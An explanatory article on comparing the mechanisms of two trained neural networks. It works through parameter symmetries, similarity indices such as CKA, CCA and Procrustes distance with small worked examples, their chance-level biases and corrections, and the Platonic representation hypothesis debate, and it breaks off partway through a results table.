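# Comparing the mechanisms of two trained neural networks: similarity indices, model stitching, interventions, circuits and shared features

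## What can be the same in two trained networks

Interpretability researchers study how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Some of them compare two networks that perform the same task to find out whether they perform it in the same way. This is rarely obvious, because two such networks often give the same output for nearly every input even though their weights and activations look unrelated when compared directly. Some of that difference is arbitrary, such as the order of the neurons in a layer, and some may be a real difference in method.

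Much practical work depends on telling these apart, because explaining even one network by hand is slow. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) points out that if a small language model and a large one share a mechanism, an analysis of the small one would also apply to the large one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) argues more broadly that if networks generally develop the same parts, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them, but otherwise they would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch.

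### Layers, representations, features and circuits

A neural network is a chain of simple functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights and usually passes each result through a fixed nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each position in the layer's output list is a unit, or neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on a set of examples. The random seed is a number that determines the starting weights and, usually, the order of the training data. Retraining with only the seed changed is therefore a way to find out how much of a network's interior comes from the task and how much from chance.

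To study one layer, a researcher runs N inputs through the network and records the activations of the layer's D units in a matrix with N rows and D columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls this matrix the representation. Each row holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each column holds one unit's responses to all the inputs. When two networks receive the same inputs, the rows of their matrices correspond, but the columns do not, because unit 7 in one network has no particular relation to unit 7 in the other. The two layers may also have different numbers of units. Outputs are easier to compare, since the column for "cat" means the same thing in both networks.

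A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. Olah and colleagues identify features with directions in a layer, meaning weighted combinations of its units. Sometimes a single unit represents a feature. In the image classifier InceptionV1, they found units that each respond to curves of a particular orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. Other units respond to several different things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which is a good reason not to treat single units as the network's basic parts.

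A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that accounts for its behaviour on one task. In a small example, each curve detector takes its input mainly from simpler line and curve detectors in an earlier layer. It has positive weights, arranged along the arc of the curve, from detectors with a similar orientation, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation.

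### Why the weights cannot be compared directly

The obvious test would be to subtract one network's weights from the other's. It fails even when the two networks compute exactly the same function. Take a network with one hidden layer, y = W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are the two weight matrices and σ is the nonlinear function. Now renumber the hidden units with a permutation matrix P, so that PW₁ replaces W₁ and W₂Pᵀ replaces W₂. As *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains, everything turns on σ acting on each unit separately, so that σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x). The new network then computes

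W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x),

which is the old function. Ten hidden units already allow 3,628,800 numberings, and two training runs from different seeds have no reason to settle on the same one. Nor can an experimenter get round this by plugging the early layers of one network into the late layers of the other. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, note that this fails even for networks that are identical apart from the order of their units.

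Without the nonlinear function, any invertible matrix Q can replace P, because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁. If Q is a rotation, the first layer rotates the hidden activations and the next layer rotates them back, and every weight may have changed. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys such symmetries. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the output. In transformers, the architecture of most language models, the attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) can be reordered. Within each head, one can also insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the "query" and "key" weights, which affect the result only through their product.

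If the list of symmetries were complete, one could put two networks into a standard form and compare their weights. This nearly works for tanh networks. Under known conditions, two of them compute the same function only if they match up to the order and signs of their units. But two ReLU networks can compute the same function even when no reordering or positive rescaling turns one into the other. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single unit that computes ReLU(ax + b). When a = 0, both b = 0 and b = −1 produce zero for every x. These theorems also apply only to networks that compute exactly the same function. Two networks trained from different seeds agree only approximately, so even a complete list of symmetries would not be enough to compare them.

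### Three networks that add two numbers

Three small networks, A, B and C, illustrate the later comparisons. Each takes two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, both with variance 1. Each network is linear, has one hidden layer, and returns x₁ + x₂.

| Network | Hidden units | Output layer | Hidden activations when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ and x₂ | adds the two units | 3 and 1 | 4 |
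| B | x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ | reads only the first unit | 4 and 2 | 4 |
| C | x₁ + x₂ | reads its single unit | 4 | 4 |

B and C add the inputs in their first layer, and their output layers only pass the sum along. A copies the inputs in its first layer and adds them in its output layer.

Inserting a matrix Q and its inverse between A's first layer and its output weights also gives B. Let Q have the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Multiplying A's first layer by Q gives B's first layer, and multiplying A's output weights (1, 1) by Q⁻¹ gives B's output weights (1, 0). This change of weights preserves the function but moves the addition from the output layer to the first layer, so we shouldn't assume that every such symmetry leaves the mechanism unchanged.

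### Five claims of sameness

Someone who says that two networks "do the same thing" may be making any of five claims:

- Same outputs: the networks give the same answers on the inputs under consideration.
- Same information: whatever a decoder can recover from one network's representation, a decoder can recover from the other's.
- Same geometry: the two representations place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart.
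- Same causal role: changing a part of one network affects its output as changing the corresponding part of the other affects the other's output.
- Same algorithm: the networks go through the same steps, at some stated level of detail.

Agreement between two networks' outputs holds for a particular set of inputs, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that a high score may only mean that those inputs were easy. Unusual inputs tend to reveal differences.

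Even when two networks' outputs agree, the information inside them may differ, since a network can carry information that its task doesn't require. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, show this for two-layer linear networks, the family to which A, B and C belong. Some of their networks drop the irrelevant parts of the input in the first layer. Others let these parts through to the hidden layer and ignore or cancel them at the output. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one hidden layer from another, the fit was worst when the first layer had kept the irrelevant parts and the second had dropped them, even when both networks computed the same function.

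Two representations can contain the same information but have different geometry. Stretching one axis of a representation a hundredfold loses no information, because the stretch can be reversed, but inputs that were close neighbours may now lie far apart. The usual summary of geometry is the similarity matrix, which contains the inner products between the representations of every pair of inputs. Indices such as CKA (centered kernel alignment) compare two networks by comparing their similarity matrices.

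A network's outputs do little to determine its table of hidden activations. Braun and colleagues showed this by training a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then adjusting it until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The adjustment didn't change the predicted digit for any image in the training set.

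Ordinary training would not produce the elephants, but it can also lead to very different similarity matrices for the same task. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks with only two hidden units on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two binary inputs is on. From random starting weights, ordinary gradient descent reached six distinct solutions in two families, and the similarity matrices were almost uncorrelated between the families. The two families compute different functions, but Theiss and colleagues also built wider networks that compute exactly the same function and have similarity matrices that are just as unrelated.

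The same paper includes a case where geometry matches but causal roles do not. Theiss and colleagues added a hidden unit with an outgoing weight of zero to one XOR solution, then duplicated the unit and rescaled both copies. These units have no effect on the network's output, but their activations still count towards the similarity matrix, and they made it more similar to that of a solution from the other family. Much of the resemblance therefore came from units that play no part in the computation. An intervention can reveal this, because overwriting the units' values leaves the output unchanged, but a similarity score cannot.

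Olah and colleagues had raised a related worry about single features. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would respond to many of the same photographs, so their activations would correlate strongly even though they detect different things.

Finally, two networks can share an algorithm. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs that decide whether each value from 1 to 10 occurs exactly once in a list of ten numbers in that range. Four of the programs sort the list and check the result against 1, 2, 3 and so on, or against the same series backwards. The other two rely on counting, since ten numbers with ten possible values include every value only if none repeats. Sun and Toneva turned each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were more than 96% accurate, so it is hard to tell from their outputs alone which ones sort and which ones count.

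An intervention may not distinguish two networks that use different algorithms either. Suppose one network sorts and another counts, and each stores its final answer in one late unit. Overwriting that unit flips the answer in both networks, so the unit has the same causal role in both, even though they reach the answer in very different ways. Testing more parts narrows the possibilities but may still leave more than one. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithmic descriptions and one algorithm can have many circuits.

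Whether two networks use the same algorithm also depends on the level of detail in the description. Any two networks with equal outputs share an algorithm if each is described as a single step from input to output, but almost no two do if the description includes every weight. Similarly, sorting upwards and sorting downwards are different algorithms only if the description includes the direction. For this reason, Sun and Toneva prefer the word "interpretation", meaning an algorithm relative to a chosen level of description.

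The five claims do not form a hierarchy in which each claim implies those below it. Braun et al. and Theiss et al. both found networks with closely matching geometry but different functions. According to Klabunde et al., one inference from one claim to another is fairly safe: if two networks clearly differ in their outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

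### Anna Karenina and snowflakes

Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme possibilities for networks that perform well. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every network is different, and changing the random seed is enough to produce incompatible internal representations. The "Anna Karenina" scenario is named after Tolstoy's opening line that all happy families are alike. In this scenario, successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations, whatever their starting weights, architecture or training objective.

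Bansal and colleagues draw two predictions from the Anna Karenina scenario about model stitching, which joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a simple trained map. Stitching two successful networks should reduce performance only slightly. If one network is better because it is larger or was trained longer or on more data, stitching its early layers into the weaker network should improve the weaker network's performance.

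Olah and colleagues use "universality" for the claim that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This claim belongs on the same side, though it concerns smaller parts. They had seen curve detectors in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), but they called this evidence anecdotal. They wanted to see matching features in several successive layers, with the same pattern of weights between them, and would not have been satisfied with correlated units alone.

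The two scenarios contradict each other only when they concern the same kind of similarity. Two networks could both represent everything the task requires, as in the Anna Karenina scenario, and still arrange it in very different geometries, as in the snowflake scenario.

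## Similarity indices: CKA, canonical correlation and Procrustes distance

A similarity index is a single score for how similar two representations of the same inputs are. It needs only recorded activations, so it takes little compute. Researchers have proposed dozens of these indices, which differ mainly in which changes to a representation do not affect the score.

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues sorts these changes into groups. Reordering changes the order of the matrix's columns. An orthogonal transformation rotates or reflects all the activations together, and reordering is a special case. Isotropic scaling multiplies every activation by the same positive number. A general invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, which alters the distances and angles between inputs. An index is invariant to a change if that change never affects its score. Adding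 a constant to a unit rarely matters, because most procedures begin by subtracting each column's mean (centring).

Networks A, B and C can serve as a test case, with the four inputs (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Over these inputs, x₁ and x₂ have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated. A fourth network, B′, is the same as B except that its second unit's activation is divided by 10. B's output layer does not use that unit, so B′ still returns x₁ + x₂.

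| Input | A | B | B′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 1, −1 | 0, 2 | 0, 0.2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1, 1 | 0, −2 | 0, −0.2 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −1, −1 | −2, 0 | −2, 0 | −2 |

### Linear CKA

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed CKA, which compares networks by their similarity matrices and so doesn't require matching up their units.

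If X and Y are the two centred representations, their similarity matrices are XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Multiply the two similarity matrices entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the norms of both matrices. The result is the cosine of the angle between them, treating each as one long list of numbers. The sum of products also equals ‖YᵀX‖², which gives the usual formula:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

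Here ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M.

In network A, the first input has an inner product of 2 with itself, 0 with the second and third inputs, and −2 with the fourth. Every entry of B's similarity matrix is exactly twice A's. CKA's normalization removes this factor of two, so CKA between A and B is 1. In C, every entry that involves the second or third input is zero, and CKA with A is 32 / (√32 × 8), or about 0.71. CKA between A and B′ is also about 0.71. Shrinking a unit whose output is unused therefore lowers the score about as much as deleting it.

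Rotating a representation by an orthogonal matrix Q leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, because XQ(XQ)ᵀ = XXᵀ. Scaling the whole representation cancels in the division, but stretching one direction does not, as B′ shows.

The "kernel" in the name refers to a more general version, in which any suitable measure of similarity between two inputs can replace the inner product. If K and L are the resulting similarity matrices and H is the matrix that does the centring, then

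CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L)), with HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (N − 1)².

HSIC is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A common alternative to the inner product is the RBF kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and a small σ emphasizes close pairs. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from both kernels in most experiments. "CKA" without qualification usually means the linear version, which statisticians have known since 1976 as the RV coefficient.

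### Canonical correlation, SVCCA and PWCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of units that match across the two networks. It begins with the weights w₁ and v₁ that make the correlation between Xw₁ and Yv₁ as high as possible, and calls that correlation ρ₁. It then finds the best pair of sums uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on, until there are p pairs, where p is the number of units in the smaller layer (assuming that no unit is redundant). The score is the mean of the ρᵢ or of their squares:

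mean CCA = (ρ₁ + … + ρₚ) / p.

Weighted sums of A's units reproduce both of B's units exactly, so both correlations are 1. They stay at 1 for B′, since correlation doesn't depend on scale. More generally, applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change them, because the weights can undo the map.

The mean CCA between A and C is also 1, although C has lost x₁ − x₂. C has only one unit, so there is only one canonical correlation to average, and it equals 1. Linear regression in both directions reveals the loss. A's units predict all of the variance in C's unit, but C's unit predicts only half of the variance in A's units.

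Two refinements of CCA are meant to keep faint, noisy directions from counting as heavily as strong ones. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first reduces each representation to its principal components, the perpendicular directions ranked by how much variance they carry. It keeps enough of them to explain a fixed share of the variance, usually 99%, and applies CCA to those. The method is guaranteed to be invariant to an affine transformation (an invertible linear map plus a shift) only if the transformation doesn't change which directions are kept, although the paper describes it simply as invariant to affine transformations. The map that produces B′ does change them, because the shrunk unit carries 0.02 of a total variance of 2.02, just under 1%, and SVCCA drops it. The score between A and B′ is still 1, because the one remaining pair correlates perfectly.

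Projection-weighted CCA, or PWCCA, keeps all the pairs but takes a weighted average. Morcos (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, gives more weight to the sums that resemble the layer's original units:

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨Xwᵢ, xⱼ⟩|,

where xⱼ is the j-th column of X. The weights come from X alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score. Rotating X can change it too, because a sum of absolute values depends on the choice of axes. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists PWCCA as sensitive even to the order of the units, but this doesn't follow from the formula, since a sum is the same in any order.

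### Procrustes distance

The orthogonal Procrustes distance comes from rotating one representation until it lies as close as possible to the other and measuring the gap that remains. Its square is

d²(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …),

where the minimum runs over all orthogonal matrices Q, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of XᵀY, the factors by which that matrix stretches space along perpendicular axes. The best rotation follows from the same calculation. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, then Q = UVᵀ.

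Unlike the indices above, this is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match. It ignores reordering and rotation but not overall scale. On the four inputs, d² between A and B is about 1.37, only because B's activations are larger. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, avoid this by dividing each centred matrix by its norm, which confines d² to the range from 0 to 2. d² is then 0 between A and B, about 0.45 between A and B′, and about 0.59 between A and C.

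The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squared singular values of XᵀY. For A and B′, one singular value is ten times the other, so the smaller one makes up 1/11 of the plain sum used in Procrustes distance but only 1/101 of the sum of squares. Weak directions therefore count for less in CKA than in Procrustes distance.

### Similarity analysis and nearest neighbours

Neuroscientists compared similarity matrices before CKA reached machine learning. Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis (RSA) in 2008. RSA computes a similarity or distance between every pair of N inputs in each network, lists the N(N − 1)/2 values below the diagonal of each matrix, and correlates the two lists. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used Pearson correlation to compare the inputs' activation vectors and Spearman correlation, which compares only rank order, to compare the lists.

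RSA's invariances depend on these choices. Rotation can change the Pearson correlation between rows but not the Euclidean distance. With Euclidean distance and Spearman correlation, RSA gives a score of 1 for A and B, whose distances differ only by a constant factor, and 0 for A and C. The two most distant pairs in A are inputs 1 and 4 and inputs 2 and 3. C also puts inputs 1 and 4 furthest apart, but it puts inputs 2 and 3 at the same point. The score is this low partly because there are only four inputs. With many normally distributed inputs it would be positive, because differences in x₁ + x₂ add to the distance in both networks. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) cites a finding by Diedrichsen and colleagues that, under certain conditions, linear CKA is equivalent to RSA on whitened data, so the two methods can be closer than this example suggests.

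Neighbour-based indices disregard large distances altogether. For each input i, one finds the k closest inputs in each network, N_X(i) and N_Y(i), and computes the overlap between the two sets:

score = (1/N) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / |N_X(i) ∪ N_Y(i)|.

With k = 2 and Euclidean distance, A and B score 1. A scores about 0.67 with both B′ and C, because the second and third inputs have become close neighbours.

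A hybrid called CKNNA restricts CKA to neighbours. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on forgetting during fine-tuning, credits it to Huh and colleagues and gives the formula

CKNNA = Σ αᵢⱼKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ αᵢⱼKᵢⱼ² · Σ αᵢⱼLᵢⱼ²),

where K and L are the centred similarity matrices. The mask αᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both networks, and 0 otherwise. If the mask admits every entry, the formula becomes ordinary CKA.

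| Index | Ignores reordering | Ignores rotation | Ignores overall scale | Ignores any invertible linear map | A and B | A and B′ | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Mean CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PWCCA | yes | no | yes | no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared Procrustes distance, unit norm | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
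| RSA, Euclidean and Spearman | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

### Should an index ignore every invertible map?

Raghu and colleagues had a good reason to want this, because the next layer's weights can undo any such map, as they do when Q turns A into B. Kornblith and colleagues object on practical and theoretical grounds.

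An index that ignores all invertible linear maps cannot usefully compare layers with at least as many units as inputs. Suppose that two representations of N inputs have the same number of units, at least N, and that the rows of each are linearly independent. Some invertible matrix then turns one exactly into the other, so the index must give both the same score against any third representation, whatever the networks have learned. Convolutional image networks easily reach this width, because each channel counts as a separate unit at every position in the image. A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 units, more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. CKA stays well defined for such layers, although its usual estimate is biased when there are few inputs.

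The theoretical objection is that training does not treat all directions alike. In a linear network, gradient descent learns high-variance input directions first, so stretching the input changes what the network learns early on, but rotating it does not. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained from different seeds tend to have similar large principal components. An index that disregards variance would give two networks that agree only in those components the same score as two that agree only in the smallest ones.

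The difference is easy to see when both indices are written in terms of principal components. Let uᵢ and vⱼ be the unit-length patterns of the components of X and Y across the inputs, and let λᵢ and μⱼ be the variance that each carries, up to a common factor. Then

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / p,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²).

CKA is therefore a form of CCA that weights each match in proportion to the variance of the matched directions. This makes sense if the directions that matter in a network have high variance, but they need not. For example, B's two units have equal variance, but its output layer uses only one of them.

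### The layer-identification test

To choose between indices, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't depend on which invariances a researcher prefers. They train two networks of the same design from different seeds, then use each index to find the layer in the second network most similar to a given layer in the first. It should be the layer at the same depth.

The test used ten small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, SVCCA at most 15.1%, and PWCCA 11.1%, which is no better than guessing among the nine layers. The choice of kernel mattered somewhat, as RBF CKA fell from 99.3% to 80.6% when σ was small.

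The indices ranked differently on transformers, so CKA's near-perfect score on the image networks does not show that it is the best index in general. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten English-to-German translation models and compared the twelve sublayers of their encoders, recording activations at four points within each sublayer. Straight after the attention or feed-forward step, PWCCA scored 96.1% and linear CKA 86.0%. After the residual connection, which adds a sublayer's input back to its output, mean squared CCA scored 95.2% and linear CKA only 73.6%.

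In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) repeated the test with ten copies each of ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) and ViT-Ti (a small vision transformer), all trained on CIFAR-10.

| Index | ResNet-18 (8 blocks) | ViT-Ti (12 blocks) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 96.11% | 34.81% |
| Procrustes distance | 19.17% | 18.33% |
| PWCCA | 12.50% | 8.33% |
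| Guessing | 12.50% | 8.33% |

CKA did much better than the other indices on ResNet-18 but failed on most blocks of the vision transformer. PWCCA again did no better or worse than guessing. But Balogh and Jelasity prepared the data differently for CKA, treating each image as one row and every activation in the block as a column. For PWCCA and Procrustes distance, they made each image position or token a separate row. This difference, rather than the formulas, may explain some of the gap.

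The test also relies on the assumption that layers at the same depth are the most alike. If two vision transformers distribute the same computation differently across their blocks, an index could correctly match layers at different depths and be marked wrong. A perfect score shows only that the index ranks each matching pair above the alternatives, not how similar the two layers are.

### Which differences should count

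Ding and colleagues tested whether the indices respond to differences that don't matter and whether they miss differences that do. To test the first, they compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their pretraining seed. Measured by PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own model. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes distance separated layers once they were four or five apart.

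To test for the second fault, they deleted the principal components of a BERT model's last layer one by one, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear classifier on what was left to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detected once an index showed a larger change than a different seed produced. CKA detected nothing until 97% of the components were gone, when accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes distance detected the deletions at about 85% (accuracy 70%) and PWCCA at about 55% (accuracy 75%). CKA weights directions by variance, which makes it less sensitive to a change of seed but also to the loss of weak directions that carry usable information.

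A high CKA score can rest on a few strong directions and reveal little about the rest. Consistent with this, Kornblith and colleagues found that in the 64-unit layer just before the output, two CIFAR-10 networks trained from different seeds shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes.

Ding and colleagues recommended Procrustes distance as the best compromise, but it does not work well in every case. Balogh and Jelasity tested how well each index tracks differences in what a linear classifier can read from a layer, across seeds and depths. On photographs of house numbers, the rank correlation for Procrustes distance was 0.99 in ResNets but not significant in vision transformers.

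A larger set of tests is unlikely to produce one winner, because the tests are based on different ideas of similarity. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, argue that there is no general ground truth for an index to match, so their benchmark for 24 indices uses six standards. Two check whether an index tracks how far networks differ in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether it can group networks by how they were trained: with true or random labels, with or without misleading shortcuts in the data, and with inputs altered to different degrees. The sixth checks whether it rates layers as less similar the further apart they are.

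The choice of index therefore determines which differences count, and it should depend on the question. Regression in both directions is the natural tool for finding what a later linear layer could recover from two representations, and for that purpose the shrunk unit in B′ is no loss. CKA, Procrustes distance or neighbour overlap is more suitable for checking whether the same inputs lie close together in both representations, which the shrunk unit does affect. None of these indices measures whether the network uses that unit, because their formulas don't include the output weights.

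## Why similarity scores come out too high or too low

The comparison of networks A and B used only four inputs, so few that even mismatched representations look alike. If B's four rows are shuffled while A's stay in order, most rows of A are paired with B's response to a different input. Yet a third of the 24 possible orders still give a linear CKA of 1, and the rest give 0.5, for an average of 0.67. A raw score therefore means little unless we know what unrelated representations would score.

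### Few inputs and many units

The chance level is high because the diagonal of a similarity matrix contains each input's inner product with itself, which is never negative. The diagonals of two matrices are therefore somewhat similar however the inputs are paired.

In a wide layer, the diagonal entries can outweigh all the others combined. If a layer has d units with independent random values of variance 1, each of the N diagonal entries is about d, while the roughly N² other entries are typically around √d in size. The diagonal then contributes about Nd² to the sum of squares, and the rest contributes about N²d. When d is much larger than N, both networks' matrices are close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so CKA is close to 1 even if the networks have nothing in common.

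Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for unrelated random data with d₁ and d₂ units, which simplifies to

chance CKA ≈ √(d₁d₂ / ((d₁ + N + 1)(d₂ + N + 1))).

For 200 inputs and 8,192 units in each layer, this gives 0.976. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the same value on random data of this size in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*.

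The bias is usually smaller in trained networks, because much of their variance lies in relatively few directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average of CKA over all ways of shuffling the inputs, a result already known for the RV coefficient:

average CKA = √(r_X r_Y) / (N − 1), with r = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances of a layer's principal components. The quantity r is the layer's effective dimension. It is 10 if ten directions share the variance equally, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. A and B both have r = 2, which gives the average of 2/3 above. With 1,024 inputs, two layers of effective dimension 100 have a chance level of about 0.10, and two of effective dimension 500 have a chance level of about 0.49.

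Debiased CKA corrects for this by leaving out the diagonal. Set the diagonal of each similarity matrix to zero, then centre the remaining entries with slightly different divisors:

k̃ᵢⱼ = kᵢⱼ − (Σₗ kᵢₗ + Σₗ kₗⱼ) / (N − 2) + Σₗₘ kₗₘ / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) for i ≠ j.

The debiased score is the cosine between the two resulting matrices. It can range from −1 to 1, and its average over all shufflings is exactly 0. For A and B, it is 1 in a third of all orders, including the correct one, and −0.5 in the others.

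Four inputs are too few even with debiasing. The debiased score between A and C is also 1, even though C has lost x₁ − x₂. According to a formula from Shi and colleagues, the typical size of the debiased score under shuffling is √(2 / (N(N − 3))), which is 0.71 for four inputs but only 0.007 for 200.

Debiasing lowered the score from 0.976 to 0.001 on Tang and colleagues' random data. When they compared layer 18 of language models from different families on 200 questions, debiasing lowered the average only from 0.718 to 0.646, so most of the similarity between these models was not due to the bias.

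The bias matters more in neuroscience, where recordings are expensive and inputs are few. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with fMRI scans of people looking at the same 720 photographs. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the real scans than for scans shuffled so that they no longer matched the photographs. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled scans and small but positive for the real ones. Debiased CKA also recovered a known pattern in which early visual areas are most like early network layers and later areas most like later layers.

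Even an unbiased score can depend on which inputs a researcher happens to choose. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that most versions of CKA became stable at 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The exception, an RBF kernel with a small σ, needed 30,000.

### Shuffled inputs as a baseline

Debiased CKA is a correction for one index. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a method that works for any index. They compute the score s, then shuffle the rows of one representation, typically 200 times, and recompute the score each time. The 95th percentile of all these scores, including s, becomes a threshold τ, and the calibrated score is

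s_cal = max((s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0),

where s_max is the highest possible score, usually 1. A perfect match still scores 1, and anything at or below the threshold scores 0. The method requires that the inputs be interchangeable. If the data contain several versions of the same photograph, for example, the shuffling has to respect those groups.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level than CKA. If the score is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, unrelated representations of N inputs average k/(N − 1), whatever their width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01.

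Scores can also come out too high because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score. The more layers the networks have, the higher this maximum tends to be, even if none of the layers are related. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying the same shuffle to all the layers, finding the maximum again, and using these shuffled maxima to set the threshold.

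### Do larger models converge?

These corrections matter for the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared model of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. Similarity scores between vision and language models rise with capability. But larger models also tend to be wider and deeper, and greater width or depth would raise raw CKA scores even if the representations did not converge.

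Gröger and colleagues tested this on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. For each pair, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the overlap between ten nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85.

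Gröger and colleagues also tried CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on the distances between close neighbours, and found no alignment after calibration. As models become more capable, their representations therefore seem to become more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours are. They call this narrower claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

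*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that convergence is not only local. The paper compares models' minimum spanning trees, which join all the inputs with the smallest total length of links. The share of links that two models have in common also rises with capability, even after calibration. This rise flattened out when the lengths of the shared links also had to match closely.

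Shi and colleagues reply that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. Such links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared, so comparing the trees mostly repeats a comparison of nearest neighbours.

They object that Gröger and colleagues take the maximum score across layers before calibrating it, so the threshold they subtract may come from different layers than the score. Suppose the best-matching layers of two models score 0.50 and have a chance level of 0.10, but another pair of layers has a chance level of 0.40. With a threshold of 0.40, the calibrated score is 0.17. In a larger model, the best score rises to 0.55 and the chance level for those layers stays at 0.10, but the other pair's chance level rises to 0.50, so the calibrated score falls to 0.10. If the best-matching layers had been calibrated on their own, the score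 would have risen from 0.44 to 0.50.

Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models, again paired with vision models. The table shows the rank correlation between the language model's size and the highest CKA over all layers, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Range of sizes (parameters) | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56–7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
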